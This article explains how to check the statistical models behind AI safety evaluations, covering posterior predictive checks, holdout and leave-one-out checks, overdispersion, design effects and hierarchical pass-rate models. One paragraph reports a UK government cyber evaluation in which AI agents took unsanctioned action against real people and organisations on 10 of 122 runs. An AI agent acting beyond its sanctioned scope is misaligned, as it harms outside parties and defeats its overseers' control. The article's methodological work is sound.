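# Posterior predictive checks and model criticism for AI safety evaluations

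## Statistical models behind safety evaluations, and how to check them

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. Evaluators give the system a set of prompts or tasks, usually run it several times on each, and report a figure such as the share of runs in which it complied with a dangerous request. Drawing conclusions about the system from those runs requires a statistical model, which is a probability rule for how evaluation results arise. Evaluators often don't write the model down, but anyone who attaches a margin of error to the figure has assumed one.

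Model criticism is the search for ways in which a fitted statistical model fails to describe the data or the question it is meant to answer. *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference* (2016) starts from the premise that "no model will be true in practice", so the aim is to locate the faults and then defend the model as an approximation or see how to revise it. The central tool is the posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Statisticians developed it on subjects such as death rates and brain scans, but it carries over easily to AI evaluations because they are experiments too. Miller (2024) described evaluations as experiments in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and complained that people who evaluate language models had largely ignored how other sciences analyse theirs.

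### How evaluation results reach a decision

Leading AI companies adopt frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying the most advanced systems at an acceptable level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the concept in 2023. These policies commonly set risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must add safeguards or change its decisions.

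OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the system's release, shows how test results can lead to decisions. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. It then encrypted the stored versions of the system, monitored all of its tool use, and required alignment evaluations that could block the system from internal use. OpenAI also announced before the release, in *path to astra*, that it would at first restrict the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers.

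Safety reports often include error margins and results from small samples. OpenAI reports Astra's refusal rates on adversarial prompts with 95% confidence intervals. For several tests it reports a failure rate of zero, but warns that zero observed failures do not establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions is slightly below its predecessor's but "within error bars". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a model that crossed a company's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks in a test of eight challenges. If the challenges count equally, each is worth 12.5 percentage points.

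In a British case from July 2026, AI agents in a government cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. That is 8.2%, and the textbook formula gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. But according to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the 122 runs covered only two challenges. The runs also involved several AI systems, and one of them accounted for most of the incidents. The textbook formula assumes that 122 runs on two challenges carry as much information as 122 runs on 122 challenges.

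### What an error bar assumes

Suppose evaluators write twenty prompts, each inviting a harmful answer, and run each prompt ten times. Two prompts produce a failure every time and the other eighteen never do, so 20 of the 200 runs fail, a rate of 10%. This all-or-nothing pattern is extreme, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Repeating every item is ordinary practice. *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper on the cost of evaluations, uses 200 items with ten runs each as a representative design.

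The usual standard error for a proportion is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The justification is the Central Limit Theorem, by which the average of many independent draws from one distribution is approximately normal. Miller spells out what this requires of an evaluation. One must imagine the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and one must treat the scores as independent of each other. Neither condition is a fact about the 200 results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* makes the connection exact: the 2026 paper derives the field's standard formulas for paired comparisons and for grouped questions as special cases of fitting a single random-effects model, in which each question shifts the score by a random amount of its own. (The formula for grouped questions needs one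 further assumption.)

A Bayesian analysis makes the same assumptions explicit. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the observed results y for a given value of the unknown failure rate θ. If runs are independent and share one rate, the likelihood is θ²⁰(1 − θ)¹⁸⁰. The prior, p(θ), describes how plausible each rate was before the data came in, and a uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior distribution, p(θ | y), which describes how plausible each rate is given the data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this model for small evaluations, partly because the posterior has a closed form. Here the posterior is Beta(21, 181), with a mean of 10.4%, a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 7% to 15%.

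They abandoned the usual formula because it is unreliable when there are few data or the rate is near 0 or 1. If there are no failures, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the rate were known exactly. After 200 runs without a failure, the Bayesian model still gives a 5% probability that the true failure rate exceeds 1.5%. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated 80,000 evaluations with known success rates. In those with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

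This corrects the interval but still treats the runs as independent. That assumption has to be checked against the data.

### The posterior predictive check

The posterior describes a failure rate, which nobody observes. What evaluators do observe is runs, so the check needs a distribution over runs. The posterior predictive distribution supplies it:

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

The symbol y_rep stands for a replicated data set. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, describe it as the data that would appear if one repeated the experiment tomorrow with the same model and the same unknown θ that produced today's results. In words, the formula takes every possible failure rate, works out how probable a new data set would be at that rate, and averages these probabilities with the posterior as weights. In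 practice few people solve the integral, since simulation does the same job:

1. Draw a failure rate from the posterior, here Beta(21, 181). One draw might be 0.12.
2. Simulate a complete data set of the original shape at that rate: twenty prompts, ten runs each, every run failing with probability 0.12.
3. Compute the test quantity, which is the feature of the data under examination, for the simulated data set.
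4. Repeat some thousands of times with a fresh draw each time, and see where the real value of the test quantity falls among the simulated ones.

Gelman and colleagues note that the procedure takes little extra work, because Bayesian software already produces the draws for step 1 and the same simulated data sets can be used for any number of test quantities.

The posterior predictive p-value summarizes the comparison in one number, Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y), where T is the test quantity. It is the share of simulated data sets in which the quantity is at least as large as in the real data. A value near 0 or 1 suggests that the model fits poorly, though statisticians disagree about how much to rely on it.

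One test quantity for the twenty prompts is the total number of failures. The simulated totals average about 21 and mostly lie between 10 and 34, so the real total of 20 is near the middle of the range. A second test quantity is the number of prompts with no failures. At a failure rate θ, a prompt has no failures in ten independent runs with probability (1 − θ)¹⁰, which averages 0.34 over the posterior. The statistical model therefore predicts about 7 prompts with no failures out of twenty. The data contain 18, and fewer than one in ten thousand simulated data sets has that many.

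| Test quantity | Real data | Average prediction if runs are independent | Posterior predictive p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 20 | about 21 | about 0.56 |
| Prompts with no failures | 18 | about 7 | below 0.0001 |
| Prompts that fail all ten runs | 2 | practically 0 | below 0.0001 |
| Variance of failures per prompt, divided by the mean | 9.5 | about 0.9 | below 0.0001 |

The last row uses a standard measure of overdispersion, which means more variation in the data than the statistical model allows. *CriticAL* (2024), a paper on automating model criticism with language models, gives the same ratio as an example of a test quantity for count data. The data here are overdispersed because runs of the same prompt resemble each other, which is the most common cause in evaluations.

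The statistical model thus passes one check and fails another on the same 200 results because the checks use different test quantities. It was bound to do well on the total because fitting sets its only adjustable number to match the overall rate. *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, a guide for users of the Python library ArviZ, warns against tests of this kind. The check uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it, so the test is lenient when fitting has already matched the test quantity. The guide recommends test quantities that are unrelated to the model's parameters and that reflect the purpose of the analysis.

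Purpose matters a good deal in safety work. An attacker who fails once can try again, so in tests that OpenAI reports for Astra, the company Gray Swan estimated the chance of at least one successful attack within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. If an evaluator used the model of independent runs to make this kind of estimate from the twenty-prompt data, they would expect ten attempts to break about 13 of the twenty prompts, but ten attempts actually break two. The faulty model therefore exaggerates the danger here, although its error bar is much too optimistic, as shown later.

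Broad test quantities can also hide a fault that a narrow one would reveal. Gelman and colleagues fitted death rates for insured people aged 35 to 64 with a model that required the rate to rise ever more steeply with age. An overall measure of misfit gave p-values of 10% and 6.3% in two versions, neither very alarming. When they plotted simulated death rates alongside the real ones, the graph showed a poor fit at the oldest ages, where the observed rate dropped from about 19 per thousand at 61 to under 9 per thousand at 63. They recommend using a graph whenever feasible.

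According to Gelman and colleagues, the posterior predictive check goes back to Irwin Guttman in 1967, and Donald Rubin gave it a formal Bayesian definition in 1984. Their own 1996 paper extended it to test quantities that depend on the unknown parameters, which lets an analyst measure how far the data are from the model itself, not only from its best fit. George Box had proposed a different check in 1980, which compares the data with the prior predictive distribution, where parameters are drawn from the prior instead of the posterior. For the twenty prompts, a uniform prior makes every total from 0 to 200 equally likely in advance, so Box's check could hardly flag a total of 20 as surprising. Posterior predictive checks are now routine enough that the manual for Stan, a programming language for statistics, covers them. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks* suggests comparing features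 such as means, standard deviations and quantiles.

### Residuals, held-out data and leave-one-out scores

A residual is the difference between an observed result and the fitted model's prediction. With a fitted rate of 10%, the statistical model predicts one failure per prompt, so the eighteen clean prompts have residuals of −1 and the two bad ones have residuals of +9. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of failures per prompt is √(10 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.95, which puts the two bad prompts about 9.5 standard deviations above the prediction. The squared standardised residuals add up to 200, compared with about 20 expected under the statistical model.

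This sum is the χ² discrepancy, and it can serve as a test quantity. Gelman and colleagues used it on a brain scan with 22,464 detector counts and obtained roughly 30,000, where chance could explain at most about 23,000. The possible causes they listed included dependence between counts and excess variation, but they could not determine the cause from the sum alone. An analyst can often do so by sorting the individual residuals by prompt, topic or date and looking for a pattern. In the running example, sorting by prompt reveals the cause immediately, but sorting by run number shows no pattern because every round of twenty runs contains exactly two failures.

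Held-out data are kept out of the fit and used only to test the model's predictions. This avoids using the same data to fit and test the model, which makes some predictive checks lenient. Held-out data also work well with posterior predictive checks. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) computes a posterior predictive p-value by comparing simulated data with held-out data instead of the data used to fit the model.

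Leave-one-out scores apply the principle to each observation in turn. The analyst fits the statistical model without observation i, notes the probability which that fit gives to the observation, takes the logarithm, and adds up the results:

ELPD-LOO = Σ log p(y_i | y_−i)

Models can be compared by their expected log pointwise predictive density (ELPD), estimated by leaving out one run at a time. Higher values are better. For the twenty prompts, the model that treats runs as independent scores −66.0. A model that gives each prompt its own failure rate, with a uniform prior on each rate, scores −19.1, because nine runs of a prompt predict the tenth very well.

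That comparison overstates the advantage of the separate-rates model if the evaluators care about new prompts, which have no earlier runs from which to estimate a rate. Leaving out a whole prompt at a time, and scoring its ten results together, gives −71.5 for independent runs and −48.0 for separate rates. The separate-rates model still scores higher, but the gap falls from 47 to 23.5. To interpret the score, the analyst has to decide whether a new observation is another run of an existing prompt or a new prompt.

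Scores of this kind rank the candidate statistical models but don't show whether the best one fits the data well, so analysts often also report a predictive check. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, the preferred model reproduced the means of all four measures and the standard deviations of three. Its held-out score per participant was −2.661, compared with −2.734 for the simplest alternative, each with a standard error of about 0.09. The paper describes the differences among its models as modest, which seems right.

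### The same estimate with a wider error

The failed check on the twenty prompts doesn't change the estimated failure rate of 10%, because every prompt had ten runs, so averaging over runs and averaging over prompts give the same number. The standard error does change. Miller advises evaluators who repeat questions to average the answers to each question first and then compute the standard error across those averages, since pooling all the answers violates the assumption of independent draws. Here the averages are two ones and eighteen zeros, with a standard deviation of 0.308. Dividing by √20 gives 0.069, so the standard error rises from 2.1 to about 6.9 percentage points.

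Survey statisticians express the same correction as a design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the formula 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of results per group and ρ is their correlation within a group. With ten runs per prompt and perfect correlation, the design effect is 10, so the 200 runs carry as much information as 20 independent ones, and the standard error grows by a factor of √10, about 3.2, to 6.7 points. The small difference from the earlier figure comes from dividing by 19 instead of 20 in the standard deviation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extends the reasoning by treating a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For estimating uncertainty by resampling, the software library *evalci* (2026) redraws whole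 groups for the same reason.

Corrections of comparable size occur in real evaluations. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and found the grouped version 3.05 times as large. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The harm from ignoring groups therefore varies widely and has to be checked for each evaluation.

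Extra runs help only to the extent that answers to the same prompt differ. Miller gives an illustration, with difficulty spread evenly over all questions, in which going from one run per question to six cuts the variance of the estimate by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. In the twenty-prompt case, a single round would have shown two failures in twenty, giving the same estimate and the same 6.9-point error as all ten rounds. *Optimal stopping* describes software that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to reduce this waste. The software stops repeating a task once its estimate is precise or stable enough, but requests more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find.

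Even 6.9 points is a rough figure. The usual 95% interval calculated from it would run from −3.5% to 23.5%, and a failure rate cannot be negative. Since each prompt behaves as a single trial, it is better to apply the Beta formula to 2 failures in 20, which gives an interval from about 3% to 30%. A developer who required a failure rate below 20% could no longer claim to meet that limit, as they could with the first interval of 7% to 15%. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the standard correction for groups also misses its stated coverage when there is little data, and *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the customary minimum, far more than the 20 prompts here.

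A poorly fitting model can also make the estimate wrong. *Accelerated inference for stochastic compartmental models with over-dispersed partial observations*, a 2025 paper on epidemics, fitted case counts with a model that allowed too little variation between time steps. Plots of simulated epidemics beside the real one showed the poor fit. The estimates were also wrong, since the fitted model implied that one infected person would infect about 8,872 others. The twenty-prompt estimate was unaffected only because every prompt had the same number of runs. If the evaluators had run the two bad prompts fifty times each and the others ten times each, the pooled failure rate would have been 36%, while the average over prompts would have stayed at 10%. Evaluations that stop early on some tasks create this imbalance, and AISI handles it with a hierarchical model, in which each task has its own success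 rate drawn from a shared distribution.

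## What a passed or failed check means

A posterior predictive check tests a statistical model on the same data used to fit it, so the model tends to look better than it should. Statisticians still disagree about how much this matters. The question is relevant to safety evaluations because a developer may offer a passed check as evidence that an error bar or a forecast is sound.

The dispute is about two properties of a check, calibration and power. A check is calibrated if its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the model is true, so that 5% of data sets give a value below 0.05. The power of a check is the probability that it rejects a false model. Posterior predictive p-values are usually not calibrated, because they bunch around 0.5 when the model is true. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) demonstrated this for several models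 and warned that it makes the values hard to interpret or compare.

### A check that cannot fail

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) work through a small case in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*. An analyst assumes that n measurements follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known variance σ², and picks the sample mean as the test quantity. If the prior is very vague, the posterior for μ is centred at the observed mean ȳ with variance σ²/n. Each simulated data set adds sampling variation, so the simulated means follow N(ȳ, 2σ²/n). Half of them therefore lie above the observed mean, and the p-value is 0.5 for any data.

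An informative prior N(μ₀, σ₀²) changes little. The p-value becomes

p = 1 − Φ( (1 − ρ)(ȳ − μ₀) / √((1 + ρ)σ²/n) ), with ρ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²/n),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements and σ = σ₀ = 1, ρ is 0.990. Even if the observed mean lies two prior standard deviations above μ₀, the p-value is 0.44. About 95% of data sets from a true model would give a value between 0.44 and 0.56, and the range narrows as n grows.

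Moran and colleagues then suppose that the data come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that the mean of a thousand draws varies as much as a single draw. The normal model is badly wrong, yet the p-value still converges to 0.5. The check on the total number of failures in the twenty-prompt example passed for the same reason.

The general rule is credited to Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura. If the test quantity is perfectly correlated with the fitted parameters, the p-value tends to 0.5 whether the model is true or false. If the two are independent, the check is calibrated. Most test quantities fall between these extremes, and it is often hard to work out where. In the Cauchy case, using the largest observation as the test quantity would have exposed the model's fault.

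### The critics and Gelman's reply

Bayarri and Berger argued against uncalibrated p-values in 2000, as did Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura in a separate paper that year. Their argument, as Moran, Cunningham and Blei recount in *Posterior Predictive Null Checks* (2021), is that we can't call a p-value surprising without knowing how often a true model would produce it. A p-value of 0.4 is unremarkable if true models produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but it is a warning if they nearly always produce values between 0.48 and 0.52. An analyst who applies the usual cut-off of 0.05 in the second case will pass many faulty models.

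A failed check is usually more informative than a passed one. Xiao-Li Meng proved in 1994 that when the model is true and its parameters are drawn from its prior, at most 2α of data sets give a posterior predictive p-value below α. A value under 0.01 is therefore still good evidence of a fault, whereas a value of 0.4 may be no evidence that the model is sound.

One proposed remedy is to recalibrate the p-value. Hjort and colleagues simulate many data sets from the prior and the model, compute the p-value for each, and rank the real p-value among them. Robins and colleagues do the same with data sets simulated from the posterior. Both methods produce evenly spread values, but Moran and colleagues show that neither necessarily restores power. In their example, the original p-value is the same for normal and Cauchy data, so the ranking reflects only random noise from the simulation.

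Andrew Gelman, who helped develop the posterior predictive check, rejects the critics' premise. In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (2013), he writes that all his models are false and that enough data would reject any of them. He wants to find where a fitted model's predictions disagree with the data in ways that affect the model's future use. He would rather the check didn't reject a false model that predicts well. He interprets a p-value of 0.4 as a 40% chance, given the model, that repeating the study would produce a larger value of the test quantity.

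Gelman's first example has a single measurement, y ~ N(θ, 1), and a prior for θ with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The measurement is 500, about five standard deviations from the prior mean. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, while the recalibrated one is 3 × 10⁻⁷. The posterior is approximately N(499.95, 1) and barely changes for prior standard deviations from 50 to 5,000, but the recalibrated p-value changes a great deal over that range. Gelman considers alarm misplaced here because the prior, though wrong, has almost no influence on the answer.

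Gelman also gives an example that goes against his own position. Suppose 990 of 1,000 values are missing, the analyst fills them in from the fitted model, and the test quantity is the skewness of the completed data. Even if the ten real values were clearly skewed, the check would almost never show it, because it would mainly compare the model with its own output. Recalibration works in this case. Gelman advises caution with any test quantity that depends heavily on values the model supplied. This advice would apply to an evaluator who imputes results for tasks that nobody ran.

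The epidemiologist Sander Greenland drew the opposite lesson from the measurement of 500. In emails that Gelman published in 2014 as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Greenland wrote that such a result would make him suspect fraud or data misrecorded by orders of magnitude, and that he would report the conflict rather than blend the prior with the data. He compared the posterior predictive check to grading a classifier on its training data. Gelman answered that "using the data twice" has no mathematical definition and that a conditional probability uses the data once. Greenland pointed out that y appears on both sides of the conditioning bar in Pr(T(y_rep) > T(y) | y).

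Gelman and Greenland made more progress on what counts as a repeat of the study. Gelman distinguishes new results from the same groups, results from new groups in the same population, and results from a population whose parameters are also drawn again. A model can predict existing groups well but new ones badly, for instance when it has plenty of data on each group but describes the differences between groups poorly. In an evaluation the groups are usually prompts, so predicting existing or new groups is the earlier choice between predicting new runs and predicting new prompts. Greenland wanted analysts to always report a check against the prior, or a recalibrated p-value, alongside the posterior check. Gelman thought looking at several kinds of repeat was a good idea but wouldn't require it.

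Gelman's position is reasonable for someone who trusts the data and will only use the posterior, but evaluators often can't trust their data that much. A broken grading script can produce a result as odd as the 500, and a posterior predictive check on the average would still pass.

### Choosing the test quantity

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, objected to the freedom analysts have to choose test quantities. He was commenting on an essay in which Gelman and Cosma Shalizi valued the check because it can reject a model without naming an alternative. Kruschke simulated 50 points from a gently curved trend with some outliers and fitted a straight line. To measure curvature, he added the residuals of the two end points and subtracted those of the two middle points. The p-value was 0.116, so the straight line passed. He then added a quadratic term,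 whose coefficient had a 95% interval from 0.201 to 0.258. This excluded zero and so revealed the curve that the check had missed.

Next, Kruschke looked for flaws in the corrected model, which had the same form as the process that generated the data. He noticed an apparent twist in the residuals, devised a test quantity to match it, and got a p-value of 0.032, which by the usual standard meant rejecting a true model. He remarks that analysts can keep trying test quantities until one gives a small p-value if they want to reject a model, or stop as soon as one doesn't if they want to keep it.

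Kruschke recommends adding a term for the suspected fault to the model and estimating it. The estimate gives the size of the fault, which a p-value does not, and the extra uncertainty of a larger model discourages fanciful additions. But the method depends on somebody suspecting the right fault, and he still relies on comparing simulated with real data to prompt that suspicion.

Passing does not single out one model either. *Posterior Predictive Null Checks* fitted models with one, two, three and four clusters to data from three clusters. All four passed, because the simpler models' clusters widened to cover the data. The p-values for three and four clusters, computed on held-out data, were 0.42 and 0.45. To separate the models, the paper simulated data from each simpler model and ran the more complex model's check on it. Data from the three-cluster model passed the four-cluster check, so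 the fourth cluster was unnecessary. Data from the one- and two-cluster models failed the three-cluster check.

### Holdout and split checks

The most direct repair is to compare the model's simulations with held-out data. Moran and colleagues call this a holdout predictive check. Li and Huggins (2022) independently developed the same method in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* and call it a single split. In the normal example, the check compares the mean of the held-out data with the mean of the data used to fit the model. If the data are normal, the gap shrinks as n grows, as the model predicts, and the p-values are evenly spread. If the data are Cauchy, the gap doesn't shrink, so the check is almost certain to reject the model when n is large enough.

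Moran and colleagues also tested a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients, using 100 simulated data sets for each setting of the prior. A loose prior let the model fit noise. The posterior predictive p-value stayed near 0.5 however loose the prior was, and neither recalibrated version detected the overfitting, but the holdout p-values fell to around 0.

Li and Huggins compared the power of the methods on count data. Their model was a Poisson distribution, whose variance must equal its mean. The data were extremely overdispersed, drawn from a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 2 and a variance of 402. They simulated 1,000 data sets at each of five sizes from 50 to 5,000 observations and tested the model at the 5% level.

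| Check | Power with the mean as test quantity | Power with the average of the squared counts |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | Near 0 | Approaches 1 |
| Single split, half held out | Levels off at about 0.9 | Approaches 1 |
| Divided split | Reaches 1 in large samples | Approaches 1 |

The posterior predictive check missed the misfit only when it used the test quantity that the fit had already matched. In this case, the gap between the two halves in the single-split check has a standard deviation about 14 times what the Poisson model predicts, and more data does not change that ratio. Roughly 11% of gaps therefore still land inside the model's 95% range by chance at every sample size, so the check's power levels off.

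Li and Huggins designed the divided split to remove that ceiling. It cuts the data into many subsets, runs a single split inside each, and tests whether the resulting p-values are evenly spread. Li and Huggins suggest using slightly fewer subsets than the square root of the number of observations. With 5,000 observations this gives about 65 subsets of 77, but with 200 it gives 13 subsets of 15, and the single split must halve each of these. They recommend the method only for large data sets.

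Splitting has other drawbacks. The p-value depends on which observations are held out, and the test quantity must be meaningful when computed on only part of the data. An influential prior also distorts the false-alarm rate, so Li and Huggins advise against a single split when the prior carries a tenth or more of the total information, and against a divided split when it carries a hundredth or more. The posterior predictive check was the more powerful method in one of their simulations, where each group had eight observations, the variance within groups was twice what the model assumed, and the test quantity was the average of the groups' 75th percentiles.

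The analyst also has to decide what to hold out. Li and Huggins found that holding out whole groups worked best when the model had the wrong distribution of group averages, and that holding out part of each group worked best when the fault was inside the groups. For data collected over time, the choice can change whether the model passes. They fitted a regression to 327,346 flights from New York in 2013 to predict delays. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.132. Holding out stretches throughout the year gave 0.626, but fitting the model to the earlier half of the year and predicting the later half gave 0.000. By the first two checks, the model described the year tolerably, but it could not forecast the later half from the earlier half.

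### Leave-one-out, uniform parametrization and aggregated checks

Leave-one-out checks give up much less data. For each omitted observation, the analyst takes the same fit used for the leave-one-out score and computes the predicted probability of a value no larger than the one observed. This probability is called the leave-one-out probability integral transform. If the model is right, these probabilities should be spread nearly evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near the ends would mean that the predictions are too narrow. For counts, the cumulative probability jumps at each possible value, so the analyst can use a random number drawn from within the jump at the observed count.

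The fits share almost all their data, so the transformed values depend on each other. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that the correlation between any two values shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but that dependence remains important when the model has many effective parameters for the amount of data. Standard tests of even spread assume independence, so they reject too rarely. Tesso and Vehtari simulated 5,000 data sets in each of six settings, with 50 groups of 5 to 15 observations and a flexible model that fitted the truth well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard choice, should have raised a false alarm in 5% of cases but did so in at most 0.2%.

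Their own tests compute a p-value at each point and combine the p-values with a formula whose extreme tail is little affected by dependence among them. The best calibrated of the three had false-alarm rates between 4.7% and 5.2%. It was also by far the most powerful when the data had heavier tails than the model, but its power fell to zero when the data had lighter tails. The other two tests were more powerful on overdispersed success counts, which resemble repeated pass-or-fail runs, but they reject true models less often than the nominal rate when the model is complex. An evaluator with data of this kind has to choose between an accurate false-alarm rate and a better chance of finding the fault.

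Uniform parametrization checks also avoid the double use of data. The analyst draws one parameter value from the posterior and uses only that value to transform every observation. If the model and its prior are both right, the drawn parameter and the data have the same joint distribution as the true parameter and the data, so the transformed values are exactly independent and uniformly distributed for data sets of any size. Because the result of a single test depends on which value was drawn, the method combines the tests from many draws. The guarantee applies to the individual draws but not to the combined result. In Tesso and Vehtari's simulations, the combined checks had false-alarm rates between 6.3% and 10.7% against a target of 5%.

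Aggregated checks are meant for models that give each observation its own hidden variable, such as its position in a few underlying dimensions. In *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, Dutta and Moran (2026) divide the data into three parts. They fit the model on the first, use the second to learn the distribution of the hidden variables, and compare simulations with the third. In 500 trials of 11,000 observations each, they fitted a model whose prior assumed one cluster of hidden values when there were actually two. Simulations from the prior failed the check, while simulations from the learned distribution gave nearly uniform p-values.

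This method requires splitting the data three ways and allows only a narrower conclusion. A pass supports the simulation procedure, not the original model, whose prior was wrong in those trials. An evaluator could use the idea to predict new prompts from a learned distribution of difficulty, but would need far more prompts than most safety tests contain.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor who must accept or refuse a developer's analysis has reason to limit false rejections to 5% while catching as many false hypotheses as possible. Gelman told Greenland that this goal had never come up in the hundreds of problems he had worked on. An analyst exploring data can draw twenty graphs, follow a hunch and change the model, and a false alarm wastes a little time. But an auditor's verdict affects somebody else, and the person who chose the statistical model may want it to pass.

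The auditor should therefore fix the test quantities, the cut-offs and the division of the data before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer can choose a quantity that the fit has already matched, and an opponent can search for one like Kruschke's twist. A true model also has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent, calibrated checks at the 5% level. Setting each cut-off at 0.5% keeps that chance below 5% but reduces the checks' power.

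The auditor needs to know a check's probability of detecting a fault large enough to change the decision, as well as its false-alarm rate, because a check that never rejects anything raises no false alarms but also detects no faults. In an evaluation with twenty prompts, ten runs of each, and about half the runs failing, a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same prompt would make the usual standard error too small by a factor of 1.4. A test of overdispersion at the 5% level would detect this about two-thirds of the time, by the standard χ² approximation. With a correlation of 0.05, it would detect the problem only about one-third of the time. Passing the test in such a small evaluation therefore can't rule out moderate dependence, and the auditor would do better to use an error bar that allows for it from the start.

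The plan must also specify what happens when a model fails a check. Since every model fails some check given enough data, automatically refusing the claim would penalize developers for collecting more. A workable rule is to add a term to the model to account for the fault, as Kruschke recommends, recompute the figure that supports the safety claim, and refuse the claim if it no longer holds. If nobody can find a model that passes the agreed checks, the developer should have to make the case without one. Which failures count depends on the purpose of the claim. The flight-delay model's failure on later months would invalidate a forecast but not a summary of the past year.

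Repeated attempts are harder to control. Suppose a check detects a fault 80% of the time, and a developer submits five models that all have it, each tested on fresh data. The chance that at least one passes is 67%. Statisticians often handle repeated testing by dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among the attempts, but that makes each check harder to fail, which helps the developer. The auditor needs a record of every attempt, including abandoned ones, and held-out data that the developer has never seen. Once the developer learns how a model failed on the held-out data and revises it, those data have become part of the fitting data, and the next attempt needs a new set. For an evaluation with only a few dozen prompts, that may mean writing a new evaluation each time.

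## Pass rates compared with a risk threshold

Many evaluations end by comparing a pass rate with a threshold. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical policy that treats a system as a concern if it answers more than 25% of a benchmark correctly. Few people would dispute that a system scoring 75% is a concern under this policy. But a policy that calls 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky relies on a difference that evaluators can't measure in practice. Near a true rate of 25%, they would need about 720,000 independent attempts for a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.1 percentage points. With 20 attempts, the standard error is 9.7 percentage points.

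Luettgau and colleagues conclude that such decisions need probabilistic criteria. An obvious one is the probability that the true rate is above the limit. A policy would still need a cut-off for that probability, and if the cut-off were 10%, the same complaint would apply to probabilities of 9.9% and 10.1%. But the probability reflects the amount of data, so a developer with a score of 20% from 20 attempts could not simply claim to be under the limit.

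The probability depends on the statistical model. HiBayES is AISI's framework, with accompanying software, for building models suited to evaluation results.

### Partial pooling

Evaluation results are nested: runs belong to tasks, and tasks belong to domains such as coding or reasoning. An analyst could pool everything and estimate one pass rate, which ignores differences between domains. Estimating each domain separately avoids that, but leaves domains with few results very uncertain. A hierarchical model is a compromise. In outline, the simplest HiBayES version is

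correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

logit(p_j) = a_j

a_j ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Domain j has n_j questions and a success rate p_j. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), turns a rate between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any real value, so a normal distribution can describe it. The typical domain has a logit of μ, and σ measures how much the logits differ between domains. The analyst sets priors on μ and σ and estimates both together with the domain logits.

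Each domain's estimate is then roughly a weighted average of its own result and the typical value. The weight on its own result is σ²/(σ² + s²), where s² is the sampling variance, about 1/(n_j p_j(1 − p_j)) on the logit scale. The estimate stays close to the domain's own result if the domain has thousands of questions, but moves towards the typical value if it has only ten. Statisticians call this method partial pooling and the movement shrinkage. HiBayES also applies partial pooling at other levels, such as subdomains within domains and domains within AI systems.

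Luettgau and colleagues use the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) to choose between statistical models. Like the leave-one-out score, WAIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. It is the log probability of the existing data under the model, minus a penalty for the model's effective number of parameters.

### The three worked analyses

The first analysis covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates Claude's success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the coding and reasoning rates.

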